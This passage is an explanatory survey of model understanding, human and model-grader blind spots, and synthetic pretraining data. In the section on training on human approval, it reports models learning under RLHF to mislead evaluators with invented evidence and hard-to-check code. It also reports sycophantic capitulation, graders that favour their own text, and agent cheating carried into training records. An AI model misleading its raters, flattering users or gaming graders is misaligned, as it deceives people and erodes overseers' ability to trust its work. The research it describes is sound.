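To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The table gives the shares of wrong answers. The paper doubles its classification error rates so that guessing scores 100%, and the table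 halves them to undo this.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The ability of these models, from 2024 and early 2025, to define a concept was clearly a poor guide to whether they could use it, but not every error may show a misunderstanding. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of those on psychological biases. In game theory, the right answer follows from the definition. For the biases, models had to match the majority view of three psychologists on whether a Reddit poster showed, for instance, naive cynicism, and informed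 people can disagree about that.

Some of the generation tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off). A person who understands Pareto optimality would probably need several attempts and might still make a mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

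*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the most important objection, that the study has no human scores on the same tasks, even though students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models. The post also halves all the study's figures on the grounds that doubling inflated them, but the study doubled only the classification rates, so the 40% error rates for generating and editing stand.

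Adding questions to the keystone made it a better predictor of later answers. In the conference version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often a model that passed the keystone got ten further classifications right. Models did so 19% of the time when the keystone was only a definition, and 40% when it also included four correct classifications. The paper calls the gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with 90% accuracy on each question would meet it only 35% of the time.

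They also tested whether models' judgments are consistent with their own output. Nine models produced five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an example. The models contradicted their own output in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1.5% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, so extra reasoning seems to remove most of this inconsistency.

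The last procedure needs no human graders. A model that has answered a standard exam question correctly writes five related questions and answers them, then writes versions of its answers that contain a subtle error. The same model grades everything, and any unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. About 31% of grades were unexpected. The paper calls its rate a lower bound because a model that wrongly approves its own mistake goes uncounted. But the procedure also treats every slip as a failure to understand a concept. In the paper's example, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, but then grades that answer as wrong. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this measure, although its answers were far more consistent in the other test. The paper does not explain this difference, which the LessWrong post raises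 as a question.

Models that can define a concept but misapply it fail in a similar way to the models in the SaliTrap results, which could state a constraint when asked but ignored it while planning. Neither failure shows that a model has no internal representation of the concept, which researchers can determine only by examining the model's internals.

### Boards, streets and orbits

The clearest evidence of an internal model comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square grid and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After the model trained on 20 million random games, only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions was illegal.

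The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the GPT's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the GPT was untrained. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activity until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, so the GPT could not have merely memorised sequences. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the board is easier to read when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour.

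A model can also predict well with a badly flawed map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly all the turns the models suggested were legal, but this is a weak test because most turns are legal at most corners in a city laid out as a grid. The researchers therefore also tested whether the models treated equivalent routes alike. If two routes end at the same corner with the same destination, every continuation that works after one also works after the other, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. The models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' directions, it included streets that don't exist and would be physically impossible.

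The flaws had practical effects. When the researchers forced a model trained on the shortest routes to take a different legal turn about 1% of the time, it completed only about two thirds of its journeys. A model trained on random routes did far better, probably because its training data included more unusual positions in the city. Bhatia's puzzle model failed for a similar reason on boards that never appeared as starting positions in its training data.

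In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further on a few examples of the forces between planets and their sun. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed only those few examples to predict the forces correctly. But the formulas that best described this model's predicted forces looked nothing like Newton's, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

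This shows that a system can predict accurately without knowing the underlying law. Kepler did the same when he described the planets' paths as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with gravity. A network that had learned something like Kepler's ellipses would fail the test of forces, but it would still have a model of orbits, though that model wouldn't extend to new problems.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports a similar split when AI systems investigate simulated universes with altered laws. In five universes with an unusual form of drag, the systems made passing predictions every time but found the correct exponent only once. In five with altered gravity, they found the exponent four times but passed the test of long-range prediction only once. These counts are very small, and the researchers had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, so the results show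 that a system can succeed at one task and fail at the other, but not how often this happens.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced computations inside a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by approximating parts of it with units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated units for Texas and then units for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, it answered Sacramento. In rhyming couplets, the model often activated a candidate for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". A model can therefore plan a rhyme, although other models can miss easy ones.

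To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. But when asked how it got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that this kind of mismatch is not unique to models, since people don't report their neural activity either when they explain their answers. That is fair, but it means an explanation is weak evidence of how a model, or a person, reached an answer. The tracing covers a small part of what the model does, and the team found it informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

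### Unfamiliar games and new proofs in 2026

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Some of the strongest evidence about current models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

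In the latter setting, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This comparison is strict because the human median excludes people who never finished the level. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

GPT-6 Astra's notes list the positions of controls, the lengths of moving parts and planned sequences of changes, in a compact shorthand that it made up as it played. They amount to a model of the game that anyone can read, although they can't show how the network represents the game internally. The difference between the two scores suggests that many failures came from losing track of earlier work, not from an inability to discover rules. ARC Prize does not call the system generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules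 and definite goals, while the real world often lacks both.

Claude can't have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had found one before. Lean could reject bad steps, but the steps Claude proposed must still have been much better than chance. Even a proof with only 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has $10^{100}$ possible versions, far too many to try at random.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that, as far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. This limits what the proof shows about AI's ability to do research independently. It matters less to whether the model can reason about mathematics, because strategic guidance doesn't supply the millions of lines needed to carry it out.

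Whether a machine-checked proof involves understanding depends partly on what a proof is. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements $A_1,\dots,A_n$, where each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j\Rightarrow A_i$. This definition doesn't require the writer or the reader to understand anything. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. The proof as first released does badly by that standard, because mathematicians could barely read it, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). But this objection is about what people understand, and it would apply equally if Claude understood every line.

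These results refute several predictions. The proofs show that "stochastic parrot" is wrong if it means that a model can only recombine what its training text contains. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically for this reason in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who took it as an insult to the models. If the phrase means only that a model chooses tokens according to probabilities, it remains true but doesn't limit what a model can achieve. The Othello experiments had already refuted the general claim that a network trained on sequences of symbols can't form a model of what they describe. Mitchell and Krakauer's 2022 judgment that models couldn't test hypotheses by acting no longer holds, at least in games like those of ARC-AGI-3.

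They also quote Browning and LeCun, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The new results don't strictly test this, because current models also learn from images and checked answers. The results also don't test the claim that a word such as "tickle" means nothing to a system that has never felt a tickle.

The Riemann proof also doesn't refute claims that language models are inconsistent. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in the same month as the proof, was still inconsistent on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

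## Why readers and automated graders miss the errors

People who hear about Claude's proof of a famous theorem may expect it to count the coffee mugs in a picture reliably, because a person who could prove the theorem almost certainly could. This inference usually works for people because they learn easy skills before hard ones, and those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A model's skills depend on what its training covered. On Humanity's First Exam, models were better at deduction than at counting, the reverse of people. A reader who judges a model like a person may therefore check its deductions but accept its counts without checking them.

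### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such inferences with almost 19,000 survey responses about questions from 79 tasks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers focused the survey on pairs that did. A small language model could predict many of the revisions. It predicted that people revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

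These inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees the first as a calculator gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. If the same user concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems, a third of its answers will be wrong.

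To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the results. If $b$ is the person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score before rescaling is

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) at $\alpha=1$, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It had the worst score (0.379) at $\alpha=99$, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

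The reversal appears in the data but is very small. The best score at $\alpha=99$ was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a far weaker model than GPT-4. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong, and people gave those answers a slightly better than 60% chance of being right for both models. The models differed by about one percentage point, which could be chance because the estimate comes from 500 pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people could foresee GPT-4's failures no better than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 failed much less often.

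Some of the failures would be hard for anyone to foresee. Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three people were playing in a football match after several swaps, then got an almost identically worded problem wrong. Experience may not correct people's expectations quickly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Both findings are from the first years of widespread chatbot use, and people may have learned since then.

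### Longer explanations and surer wording

Readers also judge an answer by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, participants' confidence would be higher for the correct one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

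The researchers then varied the explanations. Participants were more confident when an explanation began with "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure", and when it was longer. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They would have picked the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was, typically nine words.

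Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate. But it didn't improve the answers participants gave themselves on the multiple-choice questions, because they lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled the model, they were right on 33% of the questions, and the model had been right on 39%. A warning helps most if the reader can look the answer up or ask someone, and this experiment allowed neither.

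Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People reading a current model's answers will see fewer errors, but that could make them less likely to look for them.

### Fewer refusals and more plausible errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The newer models gave more correct answers and avoided fewer questions, but they gave sensible-looking wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models would have avoided.

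When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the model's answers, participants accepted wrong ones as correct roughly 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the task, according to *Nature*'s news report on the study. They did so on easy questions as well as hard ones. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which either the model made no errors or people reliably caught them.

The trend towards answering everything has not continued in all models. For several of the newer models in the 2024 study, more than 60% of the responses that weren't correct were wrong answers rather than avoidance. Artificial Analysis uses nearly the same measure, on different questions, for its hallucination rate, which is about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 but 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI reported a lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Fortune (2026) found that the company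 had revised both figures after publishing them. How often a current model guesses therefore depends largely on its developer's choices. It is less clear whether people now catch more of the wrong answers, because the human checks in the *Nature* study covered only models from 2023 and earlier.

### Training on human approval

Post-training can make errors harder to catch if the reward comes from people who miss some of them. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve by mistake. The total approval rate is

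$$ct+(1-c)f$$

Training can raise the share of answers that raters approve by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose 50% of answers are correct ($c$), and raters approve 80% of the correct answers ($t$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f$). They then approve 60% of all answers. If $f$ rises to 64%, overall approval rises to 72%, even though no more answers are correct.

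Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on people's ratings, usually through a second model that learns to predict them. The researchers trained small models this way on questions about long texts and on programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training raised the evaluators' approval without improving the models' accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model invented or selected evidence to support its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests evaluators had time to write.

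Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The time limit probably matters a great deal, since a rater with an hour and the full text would catch more of the invented evidence. But companies that collect thousands of ratings also limit the time spent on each one.

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked models factual questions and then replied that they didn't think the answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited this behaviour.

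### Models as graders

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model grade answers instead. They use these grader models to score benchmarks, provide rewards in post-training and filter training data. A grader model doesn't get tired, but it can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, is the easiest of these biases to test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had models compare two answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude 1 only 24%. The answers were deliberately similar in quality, so these rates exaggerate the problem for ordinary comparisons. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of position, but it doesn't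 improve the grader's ability to tell which answer is better.

To test whether graders favour longer answers, the same team took 23 answers containing lists and padded them with reworded copies of the items. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, and GPT-4 only twice. Better models can evidently learn to ignore crude padding. Subtler features of style are harder to separate from quality, because a well-organised answer may be more useful.

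Automated graders may also favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 preferred their own news summaries even when people rated them no better than others. Further training that made a model better at recognising its own text also strengthened the preference. This suggests that recognition contributes to it, though a model might also favour phrasing it would be likely to produce, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. Developers can avoid the most direct form of this bias by grading with another company's model.

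These experiments are several years old, but training a model against a grader still rewards it for exploiting the grader's weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, and the same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Both could be true, since a model can pad out a task to get a higher grade without breaking any rules.

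### Mistakes that models share

Checking answers with another company's model won't catch a mistake that both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. But the more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

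A panel of graders catches fewer errors when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three graders misses 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But if half of each grader's misses are errors that fool every model, just over 10% of all errors get past the panel, and adding more such graders can't reduce this below 10%. The graders' agreement would also make the missed errors look well checked.

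### Choosing between research proposals

Grader models struggle most when nobody can easily check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

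Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically reach about 60%. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

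Baig and colleagues offer a reason for this. The models' explanations often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions ruled this out. Hiding the question raised the models' agreement on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on Humanity's First Exam, scored below it. A score below 50% may be bad luck on such a small test, or the model may consistently favor something the researchers don't, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the 18 pairs.

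*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident judgments. They had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The results show that a model can't yet stand in for these researchers as a judge, but they can't show that models are worse at predicting which research will work.

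### When an experiment can settle the question

Models do much better when they can try an idea and see the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is wide (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike on TASTE, where the model's judgment is its final answer, the model could drop a poor idea after one experiment.

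In August 2026, Anthropic found a similar advantage when AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Existing benchmarks measured whether each method worked, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

A benchmark is still weaker than a proof checker, because it measures only the examples of deception that its designers included. A proof checker such as Lean rejects a false step however convincingly it is written. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong.

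## How model-written training data is made and which errors survive

An unnoticed error in a chatbot's answer usually harms only the person who reads it, but if a developer saves the answer as training data, another model can learn the error and repeat it to many people. Synthetic data is training text written by a model instead of by people. The model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining alone.

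### From seed to student

A developer starts with seeds, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles, keywords or math problems, which keep the teacher's output varied. The developer puts each seed into a prompt with instructions for what to write, samples one or more outputs, throws away those that fail a check and mixes the rest with human text. The student then trains on the mixture. Next-token prediction works the same way on false sentences as on true ones, so the student also learns from any errors the check misses.

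*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, following randomly drawn instructions on the question's type, difficulty and language and the kind of person asking. A second model received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote its reasoning and an answer. The pipeline used every passage 100 times.

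A teacher's errors are harder to find when it is allowed to depart further from its seed. A rewrite restates an existing document, so anyone can compare the two. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the teacher had to turn an advertisement for a Porsche part into questions and answers. The advertisement said the part "offers 100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The teacher asked for the cooling area of the stock unit and answered "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The mistake is obvious next to the original, but a program that checked only for a question followed by an answer would have accepted it.

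New textbook-style text has no original to check it against. In the same study, the teacher outlined a ten-chapter book from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One sample outline, for a book on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, lists the team's two main fields as Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League. The Gulf Coast League is not a field, and the outline contained nothing the teacher could use to correct the error when it wrote the chapter.

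Question-and-answer pairs can come from a document, as in the Porsche example, or from the teacher's memory. Answers from memory can include facts the teacher invented. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that 11 of 40 checked training answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, contained a clear factual error, such as an invented minimum score or a made-up statistic credited to a real organisation. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

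For math and programming problems, a program can check the result. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, a 2026 paper on training student models to reason, describes the usual procedure. The teacher model writes a solution to a problem with a known answer, and the developer keeps the solution only if its final answer matches the known one.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) roughly estimates how often unchecked documents contain errors. A grader model looked for factual errors in 10,000 documents from each of three sources. It found them in 1.8% of real documents, 15.1% of synthetic documents from a smaller run and 8.7% of those from a larger run. About a third of the documents contained nothing it could judge, and without them the rates are 2.6%, 23% and 13%.

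### How synthetic text affects pretraining

To measure how much each kind of training text helps, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. For most of the study, they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn unfiltered web pages into encyclopedia-style text, question-and-answer text and textbooks. They trained each model on web text, on one kind of synthetic text, or on a mixture that was one third or two thirds synthetic. They then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, including court opinions, patents and film subtitles.

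For students with a billion parameters, they fitted the results to the curve

$$\text{loss}(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are constants for each mixture. The first term shrinks as the training data grows, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4% on average.

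Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on web text, but at large data budgets, a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly higher losses on many of the test collections. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks remained worse than web text. In a finer search, the best share of rewrites settled at about 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs.

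Some of the highest losses came from tokens that were nearly absent from a training set, including blank lines and Danish and Turkish words. Every training set had such gaps, which helps explain why mixtures did well. Kang and colleagues also found that a teacher with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion, and was worse for encyclopedia-style rewrites.

Because the web text was unfiltered, some of the benefit of rewriting could come from removing menus and advertising. Niklaus and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing rewrites with filtered web collections. They trained students with 1.2 billion parameters on an equal mix of rewritten and original text and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Students trained on the best web collection scored 13.8, while those whose mix included pages rewritten as tutorials, lists of common questions, tables or math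 word problems scored 14.3 to 15.3. Students trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3, mostly because they got worse at everyday language and common sense.

The two studies agree about rewriting, but their results on SYNTH seem to conflict. Niklaus and colleagues gave it a score of 10.0, below three of the four web collections. In *It's All Training*, a student trained on SYNTH beat students trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. SYNTH consists largely of questions with reasoning and answers, so training on it is good practice for answering test questions. The other students couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had further training. Niklaus and colleagues instead tested students by having them complete text after a few examples, and stopped training much earlier.

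Low loss also doesn't show that a student has its facts right, because an error like the one about the Porsche part hardly changes an average over billions of tokens. Both studies cover a single round of training, so they can't show what happens when each student becomes the next teacher.

To mix in human text, developers must be able to recognise it, but web pages now contain a lot of model output. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of unknown origin on its vocabulary, its rare phrases and how much three small models differ in predicting the text. The score ranked test collections by how much synthetic text they contained. In a small training test, however, the synthetic text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing too much text risked discarding good human writing.

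### Which failures get into the data

Most of the failures that testers have found in language models can enter synthetic data, though not always as a false statement.

| Failure in the teacher | How it enters the data | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same or a reworded question | Some sampled answers are wrong | Several answers to compare, or a known answer |
| Going along with an impossible premise | A sensible-looking plan for a task nobody could carry out | A separate question about the premise, or a human reader |
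| Invented facts | False details in the same confident style as true ones | The source document, or a search |
| A common phrase in place of a rare one | Small changes of meaning in a rewrite | A word-by-word comparison with the original |
| Miscounted letters or digits | Wrong results and wrong steps | A short program |
| Facts recalled in only one order | Nothing false, but the other order stays missing | A count of how often each order appears |
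| Details lost in long documents or conversations | Rewrites that omit or confuse passages | Checks on one short section at a time |
| Cheating by agents | Records of tasks that passed an automatic test | A review of the agent's actions as well as the result |
| Rare failures | Too few cases to notice | A deliberate search |

Comparing several answers from one teacher model catches only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Even the best models got some questions on Humanity's First Exam wrong every time.

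Model-written text is much easier to check against a source document. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) tested three grader models on 200 passages and found that they judged whether a model's continuation was true more accurately when they could also see the original, usually human-written continuation.

A quality filter can also favour the less useful data. When Niklaus and colleagues prompted two small models to write math word problems with solutions, Qwen 3 always supplied both parts, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. A filter for completeness would have favoured Qwen 3, yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to SmolLM2's more varied wording, though SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

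### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 items and 10% of them are wrong. A filter catches 80% of the wrong items and mistakenly rejects 10% of the good ones. It leaves 20 of the 100 wrong items and 810 of the 900 good ones, so 20 of the remaining 830 items are wrong, or 2.4%. In general, if $e$ is the teacher's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the filter catches and $r$ the share of good items that it rejects, the share of wrong items left is

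$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

If the same filter catches only 30% of the errors, 70 wrong items remain among 880, or 8%. The developer has thrown away 120 items and reduced the error rate by just two percentage points. Dividing the wrong items left by the good items left shows when a filter helps at all:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{good}}=\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{1-c}{1-r}$$

The filter improves the data only if $c$ is larger than $r$. A grader that rejects good and bad items at the same rate shrinks the dataset without making it cleaner.

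A grader model is likely to catch a smaller share of errors, $c$, if it makes the same mistakes as the teacher. Suppose half of the teacher's errors are slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, and the other half are systematic errors that the grader tends to make too. If the grader catches 90% of the slips but only 5% of the systematic errors, $c$ is 47.5% and 6.1% of the remaining items are wrong. About 90% of the remaining errors are then systematic. These are also likely to do more damage than slips, because other examples usually contradict a slip, while a systematic error appears the same way each time. Running the same grader again would remove most of the remaining slips but almost none of the systematic errors.

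The developer may not notice, because a student model that has learned these errors will score well with a grader that shares them. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* warns that its own results may have this problem, because models from one family judged both the training answers and the finished student. Using a grader from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Error rates can also differ widely between topics, which the average does not show. With the better filter ($c$ = 80%), 0.2% of the remaining items are wrong on a topic where the teacher is wrong 1% of the time, and about two thirds are wrong on a topic where it is wrong 90% of the time.

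### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

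Results on factual tests were different. Natural Questions contains short questions on the kinds of subjects Wikipedia covers, and the table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7-billion student | 13-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Shared conversations and similar data | 10% | 15% |
| Synthetic questions in the style of the test | 22% | 27% |

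ChatGPT itself scored 31%. The students had copied its style closely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning method, neatly organized into an introduction, a list of differences and a summary.

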